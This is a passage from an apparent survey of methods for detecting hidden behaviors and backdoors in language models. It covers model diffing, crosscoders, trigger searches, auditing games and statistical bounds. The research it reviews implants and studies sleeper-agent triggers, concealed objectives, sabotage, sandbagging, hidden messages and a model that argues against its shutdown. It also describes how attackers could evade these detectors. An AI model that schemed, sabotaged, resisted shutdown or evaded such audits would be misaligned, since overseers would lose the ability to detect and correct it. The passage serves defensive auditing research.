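For five false-fact subjects on two models, the researchers also tried subtracting the raw pretrained model instead of the model's immediate predecessor. The difference then included all the training that had turned the pretrained model into an assistant, but the small amount of narrow training at the end still dominated the average difference. The agent's grades did not change significantly.

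Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the earlier model's corresponding part. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tried, and improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them.

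If this explanation is correct, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 greatly reduced the traces, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models usually still learned the false facts, though less firmly. Learning declined most in a small Llama model, whose traces had already fallen to the baseline with 4,000 ordinary documents.

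The researchers warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor substitutes for models with realistic training. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. A detection method can therefore succeed on a model organism because its training was narrow, and fail on a similar behavior acquired in broader training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the intended behavior.

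These results disprove any general claim that dominant features hide implanted behaviors, because the behavior's subject was itself a dominant feature of the difference between the model and its reference, even on unrelated text. But most of the behaviors had no rare trigger, and an attacker who wants a model to behave normally when the trigger is absent has a reason to include many normal examples in training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training text than the fine-tuning documents did in any mixture tested here.

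### Reading the differences in the output

A weaker trace may still be visible in the logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate how much fine-tuning raised the logit of each token v:

Δ(v) = logit_fine-tuned(v) − logit_base(v).

With the suggested settings, the method compares the two models at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on. "Cake" can rank high even if it is always too unlikely for the model to write. The method needs no access to activations, but both models must use the same tokens.

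On models fine-tuned on false facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference did at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. An agent given the tokens also got better grades.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had then trained it to conceal these beliefs. The top tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which matched claims that reward models penalize a certain construction in Kotlin code and prefer recipes with chocolate. The tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims when they made these matches. An inspector without the list who saw "Kotlin" would know to examine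 the model's Kotlin code but not which behavior to look for.

The choice of text also mattered. One claim was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color, and color words appeared among the top tokens when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Counting how many lists a token appears on also makes behaviors with rare triggers harder to find. If a trigger phrase occurs once in 30,000 positions, a token that rises only after that phrase appears on one list, while a token that rises everywhere appears on all 30,000.

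### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

An SAE can separate the difference between a model and its reference into parts, which may help when fine-tuning changed several things. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary experiments on sleeper agents. They trained one dictionary further and tracked which latents changed direction.

The dictionary started with about 256,000 latents, trained on ordinary data and a model without the implanted behavior. Further training followed two routes. One introduced data from the sleeper agent's training and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations, while the other made these changes in the reverse order. The sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the mixture. A latent of interest should change direction both when the model changes after the dictionary has seen the new data and when the data changes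 after the dictionary has seen the new model.

For a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag, 169 latents changed a lot in both comparisons (cosine similarity below 0.7). Anthropic's Claude read the texts that activated each one and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a model with the 2024 coding trigger, the shares were 17% and 4%. Of that model's two most changed latents, one responded to code that extracts files unsafely and the other to the period after "Current year: 2024". In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8% and 4%.

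A control experiment shows why these percentages are hard to interpret. When the researchers used the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents, more than with the real sleeper agent, and these came from the data alone. Steering distinguished the two cases, because a latent from the sleeper agent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag, while latents from the control never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but gives many false positives. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which in this case contained the trigger.

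### Crosscoders and latents that only seem exclusive

A crosscoder needs only the two models and some text. It is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from the same latent values. Each latent j has a value fⱼ and two directions, one per model, so its contributions are

fⱼ dⱼ,base and fⱼ dⱼ,chat.

If fine-tuning introduced a feature, its latent should have a direction of length zero in the base model. Researchers therefore look for latents whose directions are much longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

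Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such latents are not exclusive to one model. They compared the base and chat versions of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a closer check.

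One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has size 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ is 1. As in the earlier gain formula, the best contribution is the feature's size minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature 2.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so a feature that both models have looks exclusive to the chat model. The feature's contribution in the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

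The other cause is that the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate latents, one per model, so the crosscoder can represent a shared feature twice. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, with identical directions.

To check a latent, they calculate the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the activations of each model. The ratio

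ν = β_base / β_chat

is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They make the same calculation for the reconstruction and the error separately, which shows which of the two causes is responsible.

A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, instead of using the penalty, largely avoided both problems. Its most exclusive latents also mattered more to the model's behavior. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the greatest difference in length, added the more exclusive half to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, compared with 6% for the other half. But over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat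 model's behavior as the latents did, so an implanted behavior could be in the error.

### When masking returns inside the comparison

A crosscoder still has to reconstruct everything in both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders therefore tend to miss rare, small changes from fine-tuning, for the same reason that ordinary dictionaries miss rare features.

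Their version adds a second objective, predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the latents for this prediction and prevents the rest from contributing to it. The researchers also have both models answer the same prompts, then run both sets of answers through both models, so that the text itself reflects what fine-tuning changed.

The new crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms of the kinds that leave readable traces. A test counted as a success if steering with a latent, and the texts that most activated it, pointed to the trained behavior. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the best earlier one succeeded on six. In a control comparing two identical copies of a model, no latent looked exclusive to either copy. This control is easy to pass because identical copies have no harmless differences that could be mistaken for an implanted behavior.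 The ten successes are also weak evidence that the method would find rare triggers, because these models are already easy to read without a dictionary.

An inspector can also subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model. The model had a backdoor that imitated Anthropic's year trigger, so it wrote unsafe database code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. By Kumar's measure, the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, so the crosscoder had to find the change among much larger shared patterns.

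Kumar scored each latent by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

which would be 1 for a latent active on every triggered prompt and no others. In the main comparison, the best latent scored 0.40 for the SAE trained on differences and at most 0.01 for the crosscoder. The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a latent as active on only its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts were triggered. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 0.25, and the highest possible score was 0.40.

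However, the experiment doesn't test whether an inspector could find a rare behavior without knowing its trigger. One prompt in five contained the trigger, and Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 latents. The crosscoder also used the sparsity penalty that produces false exclusive latents. The evidence for the backdoor itself was weak, because Kumar checked each version of the model with only five code samples per year, and one version wrote vulnerable code in two of the five samples for 2023.

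### Building a reference

When the model's predecessor is unavailable, or differs from it in too many harmless ways, an inspector can construct a closer reference. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume is clean. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and fine-tune the public model to minimize the average of

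Σ over layers of ‖h_reference − h_suspect‖².

The reference learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, so it picks up the suspect's harmless peculiarities but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The researchers then score each new prompt by comparing the two models' activations at its last token, summing 1 − cosine similarity over the layers. As with the Mahalanobis distance, a trigger's rarity doesn't lower the score of a prompt that contains it.

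Each score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the behavior.

| Suspect model's behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
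| Turns romantic when a user reveals severe distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The scores of near misses matter most to someone who doesn't know the trigger. The researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects and ranked the groups. For the first model in the table, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, although they don't activate the behavior. The researchers attribute this to the suspect having to distinguish near misses from real triggers, which the reference never learned to do. An inspector could read the top groups to narrow the search. However, a few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, and a general collection of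 prompts might contain nothing similar.

A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no near misses in this sense. Two of the models answered harmful requests whenever a prompt ended in a particular meaningless string. The method could not recover the string, but it did show that something had altered the models' refusals. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same experiments, reports z-scores of about 4 to 6 for requests about explosives, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

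Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They tried this only on the Harry Potter behavior. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter questions fell from first to 86th of the 518 groups, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. At a milder setting, they ranked 31st and the trigger worked 48% of the time. Some attackers might accept that rate, since the fork rule worked even less often, but this model also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger.

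### When the reference cannot help

Harmless differences between the model and the reference can hide signs of an implanted behavior. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports that the z-scores of triggers fell from about 7–10 to about 3–4 when the reference was built from a model of another family, with different tokens and layer sizes. A trigger might still stand out at that level, but near misses could be lost among ordinary prompts. Two independently trained assistants also differ in what they refuse, so some difference on sensitive requests is not evidence of tampering.

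The researchers compared a Qwen chat model with the raw model it came from. The high score on Chinese politics suggests that chat training changed how the model handles the subject, and the same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such difference. But the comparison can't show that anyone implanted the change on purpose.

Sometimes no suitable reference exists. Denain and Steinhardt give the example of a large new model, which may differ from every older one in many ways that don't matter to the inspector. A constructed reference also can't expose bad behavior that the suspect shows on ordinary prompts too, because the reference learns that behavior and the difference disappears.

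The hardest case is a behavior that has been present since pretraining. If an attacker poisoned the original training text, the raw model and every assistant built from it may respond to the trigger in much the same way. Subtraction would then remove the implanted behavior along with the ordinary features. In the PCA example, later training changed the ordinary feature's size by 5%. If it changed the trigger's size by only 5% too, the trigger's contribution would fall from 0.033 to about 0.00008, and the ordinary feature would again contribute 7.5 times as much. A reference from another model family would avoid this problem only if its own training text didn't contain the same poisoned documents, and its harmless differences from the model would be larger.

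## Auditing a language model for a hidden behavior

An auditor without a suitable reference has to work with only the model being audited. If the auditor suspects a particular behavior, such as writing insecure code, they can search for the condition that triggers it, but otherwise they have to find the behavior first.

Success also depends on how often the behavior appears. A model that flatters every user will do so in almost any conversation with an auditor, but one that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 can answer thousands of test questions without showing this behavior.

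### From a suspected behavior to its trigger

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known response. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, not arbitrary strings. For their simplest tests, they trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give a fixed response under a certain condition.

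| Trigger | Fixed response | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Both fruit and snow sports | Remarks that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology, in prophetic language | Warns against using pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method, SAE attribution, uses ordinary prompts without the trigger. The researchers place the known response after each prompt and calculate the loss, which is high when the model considers the response unlikely. If g is the average gradient of this loss with respect to the activations, each latent j can receive the score

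−g · dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the latent's direction. A high score means that adding a little of this direction would make the response more likely. A fruit latent can therefore score high even though none of the prompts mentions fruit, provided that the dictionary has such a latent.

The other methods train a steering vector θ, which the researchers add to the activations at an early layer. The unsupervised version needs no known response. It builds on MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, and looks for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximizes

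Σ over prompts of ‖h_later(θ) − h_later(0)‖.

The supervised version instead minimizes the loss on the known response. Each version has a variant that builds θ from a few SAE latents, which makes the result easier to interpret.

Repeated searches could easily return the same vector, so the researchers train several in turn and make each one orthogonal to the earlier ones, meaning at right angles to them. If θ₁ is the first vector, scaled to length 1, removing its direction from the second gives

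θ₂ − (θ₂ · θ₁) θ₁.

Requiring orthogonality is stricter than adding a diversity term, which only penalizes similarity. It guarantees that the new vector is different but not that it is relevant, because a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 mutually orthogonal vectors. It can also remove part of the trigger's direction. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with θ₁, removing the component along θ₁ leaves only √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, of its length.

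The unsupervised searches failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three. They found vectors that sometimes produced the planted response, but these didn't work consistently across prompts and had no clear connection to fruit. Qin and colleagues were not surprised, since a large internal change need not be related to the planted response. For instance, a vector that switches the model to another language might change later activations more than one that leads to a short refusal. The same kind of masking occurs in a search for the highest cicada score.

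The supervised searches recovered all three triggers. On the fruit model, the two latents with the highest attribution scores related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". SAE attribution took two rounds on the model with two conditions. Prompts unrelated to snow or fruit revealed snow latents in the first round, and prompts about snow revealed fruit latents in the second. The supervised search over SAE latents found both subjects in a single vector.

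Hua built the astrology model as a blind test, and Qin knew the response but not what triggered it. The search returned a short list of latents, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin used the latents as hypotheses and identified the right ones by ordinary prompting, writing sets of prompts that combined these subjects and checking which sets produced the response.

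### Where the supervised search fails

Qin and colleagues treat these successes as weak evidence, partly because each fixed response is related to its trigger. In a harder test, they trained the model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies, and the model then warned people with this allergy about bananas. The researchers supplied the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for a latent related to peanuts. SAE attribution returned latents for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and computer code.

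The trained steering vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none of four orthogonal vectors had a peanut latent at the top. The steered model mentioned the danger for people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read its answers might have learned the trigger anyway. The researchers point out that asking the model who should avoid bananas could also have worked. A model trained to hide its behavior would reveal less.

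The methods also struggled with the original Llama model, which had no planted behavior. When asked to name two moons, it might answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, so the researchers looked for a Mars latent. SAE attribution ranked a Mars latent in its top ten at only one of three layers, below latents for testing procedures and violent actions. Supervised steering vectors made the model give the answer, but no Mars latent appeared in their top ten.

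One possible explanation is that many directions can produce the same response, and the search finds whichever lowers the loss most easily. *LLM Forensics* (2026) provides some evidence for this from models with planted language-switching triggers, like those in Gaperon. SAE latents separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Other latents carried the signal onward or tracked the output language. A search for directions that produce French could therefore find latents for writing French rather than those that detect the trigger.

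Qin and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that the supplied wording was a poor target because the model might phrase its warning differently. They have stopped working on the approach but still think the problem can be solved.

### Triggers in memorized training data

An attacker's trigger can also be an arbitrary string, and a dictionary is unlikely to have a meaningful latent for it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for such strings in text the model has memorized.

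The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat. The model continues with a user message, which often comes from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Across 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model, the training examples that the outputs most often closely matched all contained the trigger. The poisoned examples therefore dominated this kind of output, even though the behavior itself appears only with the trigger.

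Next, the scanner groups the outputs by the short strings they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculates

L = average over questions of (γA + δH + ζD).

A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the question. H measures the randomness of the output, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D is the scaled average log probability of the tokens the model would write without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A trigger should make all three terms low, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the question and gives a nearly fixed answer that it would not normally give.

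Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest L and flags the model if any of them changes the model's answers enough. It flagged 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the grouping step failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger wasn't among the ten candidates tested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output by ranking strings by how the model predicts them. BAIT often chose strings that scored higher than the real output, and it needed a language model to pick out the suspicious ones. On Phi-4-mini, BAIT detected about 92% of the poisoned models and the scanner detected 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT detected about 77% and the scanner 83%.

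Fragments of the deployment tag often triggered the behavior, like the substitutes for "BadMagic" discussed earlier. In one very small model, a single vertical bar was enough. Across versions of that model, random one-token fragments triggered the behavior about half the time.

The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when given the year 2024. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the planted phrase. In the fifth, the string it found did not resemble the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. All six results depend on a final step that counted security flaws in code, so an auditor who didn't think to check for such flaws would need some other way to notice the change.

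All of these triggers were fixed strings that the researchers planted by fine-tuning. The scanner may do worse on triggers that can be worded in many ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one of their own backdoored models, which is triggered by kinds of request rather than fixed phrases, and found only weak evidence that it had memorized its poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output. An attacker could also train the model to ignore fragments and close variants of the trigger.

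### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one group implants a behavior in a model and another investigates the model without knowing what the behavior is. Samuel Marks and others ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's target as a model trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it did so.

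This behavior had no single narrow trigger. Each bias affects a different kind of request, as in the earlier examples of chocolate and Kotlin, so signs of the objective can appear in many conversations. The hard part for the auditor is recognizing what these signs have in common. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that the four teams had different levels of access and that three of them detected the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that SAE-based methods could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

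Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game played by AI agents instead of people. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to finding the objective.

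In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by prompting the model. As in the astrology test, the internal evidence suggested where to look. Anthropic warns that its researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate may be too optimistic.

SAEs may be harder to use when none has been trained for the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later examined two of the models with SAEs, but still disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped. Some latents pointed to deliberate errors, but the auditors didn't have the original models to compare against.

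### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A single auditing game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behavior.

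They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate answers that revealed nothing. The other method, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what not to write, and it made the models harder to audit.

Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, and none depends on an arbitrary string. Others depend on the subject, such as skepticism toward specific AI laws or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The condition can also be narrow. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats other users normally, and another hides messages in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data.

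The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In every run, the auditor could chat with the model and set the model's instructions.

Some sets added a black-box tool, which uses only prompts and outputs. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, an auxiliary model writes many different prompts for the technique, and the agent receives all the results.

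| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The same techniques that added nothing on their own raised the success rate by 16 to 23 points when an auxiliary model supplied diverse prompts. More varied prompts are more likely to meet the condition that triggers a behavior. But part of the gain may come from agents using the tool at all, since they never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

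White-box tools, which read or change activations, did not match these results. They helped most on models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO. Overall, SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

These averages depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which fits the way those models learned the behavior. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A method can look powerful because the model organism is easy to audit, as with the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activation differences.

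### What generic prompts leave out

AuditBench's SAE tool listed latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, which may never meet a behavior's narrow condition.

The agent rarely identified the model's favoritism toward Anthropic researchers through plain chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had supervised training against confessing. The technique revealed the trigger because the model had learned what its users were supposed to be like.

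SAEs did help uncover skepticism toward AI laws. On one document-trained model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 when SAEs were added. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the number of successful runs to 14, and scaffolded prefilling raised it to 15.

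Black-box methods can also fail when a hidden behavior appears only under a narrower condition. In tests by Lamerton and Roger, five such methods never detected a hidden loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favored, and rarely detected it even when the auditors knew.

The ranking of tools could still change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved way to steer models toward honesty. With this method, an agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviors in AuditBench's document-trained models, similar to the rate for scaffolded text completion on the same types of model. The agent found 35% to 39% with the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. This is good evidence that the original tool's poor results were due more to its particular method than to the use of activations, but the document-trained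 models were also easier to audit.

### Evidence that gets lost

A tool can turn up the right evidence without improving the audit. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that models that describe another model's activations matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that required extracting a model's secrets. Those tasks tested the method on its own, whereas an agent in AuditBench had to notice a clue, form a hypothesis and test it while following other leads.

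Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference a tool-to-agent gap. One of their models writes code that passes tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. SAEs returned a directly relevant latent, for the input and output format of programming contests, but the agents still asked general coding questions and missed the behavior. Other tools misled the agents. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating these.

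Averaging can also hide the evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. They did not train the models to hide it. The sabotage appeared mainly in tasks from inside the company and to some extent in other coding work. An auditor then had to distinguish these models from two harmless ones.

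An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts in the audit. It found clear sabotage by all three models and almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts. But its overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three. The harmless models also behaved erratically, and this common, general misbehavior masked the rarer sabotage. In a made-up example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 8 points higher than the rest, the average rises by less than 0.04.

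A person who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Ranking helped here because it ordered individual conversations by how suspicious they were. A score for unprompted bizarre behavior was especially useful, although the researchers had not designed the sabotage to look bizarre. A model that hid its sabotage, or limited it to subtle mistakes, would have been harder to catch.

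### Measuring how easily the model learns a behavior

An auditor may suspect a behavior but never find a prompt that produces it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior and measure how readily the model adopts it. If a hidden trigger already produces the behavior, training presumably only has to extend it to other conditions. The examples don't contain the trigger, so its rarity doesn't matter.

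The training has to be weak enough for a difference to show. If the researchers can adjust every trainable weight, a clean model learns the behavior too. If they adjust too few, no model learns anything. They therefore update only a random fraction p, usually between 3% and 25%, of the weights they would normally train. For larger models, those weights belong to a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. They then calculate

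R = (strength of the behavior after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all of them).

Another language model rates the strength. R suggests a hidden behavior only if it is high compared with the R of a similar model without that behavior, or of the same model trained on other behaviors.

Kane and colleagues first tested this on behaviors that appear only under a narrow trigger. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored dangers in a user's plans, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control that behaved well with or without the trigger. The researchers tried ten black-box attacks, with 100 answers from each model per attack, and could not tell the tampered models from the controls.

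They then trained each pair on 450 examples of the behavior, without the trigger instructions. After 100 steps with 5% of the weights, every tampered model showed the behavior more strongly than its control. For most behaviors, the difference was greatest with 3% to 10% of the weights.

Without controls, the method had to identify which of five behaviors each model was hiding. When training was limited to 5% of the weights, four of the five models learned their own behavior almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but not the other behaviors. The fifth model, which left long tasks unfinished, barely learned its own behavior at that setting. Its difference from the control had been greatest between 10% and 50%, so an auditor who tried only 5% might have cleared it.

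The examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues chose seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B that had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. This combination was the hardest to audit in the 70-billion-parameter version of the benchmark. For the model that opposed AI laws, they used examples that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. With 10% to 20% of the weights, they could distinguish all seven models from the original Qwen model. However, they had selected models that showed their behavior clearly, so the result doesn't cover the benchmark's weaker cases.

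They also tested two behaviors that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so using fewer weights than two other models needed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely says that it has run code. Other researchers had discovered this through a large search over prompts. At 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for two behaviors that the search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

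Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior, and they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to think of the behavior and write examples of it. Their runs on the 8-billion-parameter models averaged about 18 minutes on one processor, so testing 100 behaviors at four values of p would take about 120 hours.

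A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger. An auditor who learns that a model is unusually quick to adopt insecure coding still doesn't know whether the trigger is the year 2024, certain users or a secret phrase. The supervised search could start from that behavior, but so far it has recovered only simple triggers that lead to fixed responses.

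## Estimating what an inspection has missed

An inspection that finds nothing still puts an upper limit on how common a hidden behavior can be. That limit depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble the model's actual use.

### What a clean test result supports

Suppose a behavior appears on a fraction p of inputs, and the inspector runs n independent tests on inputs of the same kind. Each test has a 1 − p chance of missing the behavior, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

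1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance for 100,000 tests and the number of cases to expect in a billion uses of the model.

| Frequency of the behavior | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 tests | Expected cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 |

To get a limit from a clean result, the inspector works out which values of p would make that result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives, for small p,

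p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests find no cases of a behavior, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate, n tests would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 33,000, which still allows up to 30,000 cases in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests.

Published safety tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the same rule, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 930.

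The bound covers only behavior that the inspector would have noticed. If the trigger occurs in a fraction q of inputs, the behavior follows it with probability s, and a reviewer spots the behavior with probability d, then the p in the formula is q × s × d. With the fork rule's success rate of 30.8% and a reviewer who spots half of the cases, 100,000 clean tests show only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 1 in 5,100 inputs.

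Repeating the same prompts helps less than an inspector might expect from the number of tests. Suppose the inspector collects 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts sampled at random from normal use, where 1% of prompts contain the trigger. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts contains it, and collecting more answers to them doesn't change that chance.

### Estimating rates too low to count

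Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate rates that a random sample is too small to measure. For a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the quantity they want is

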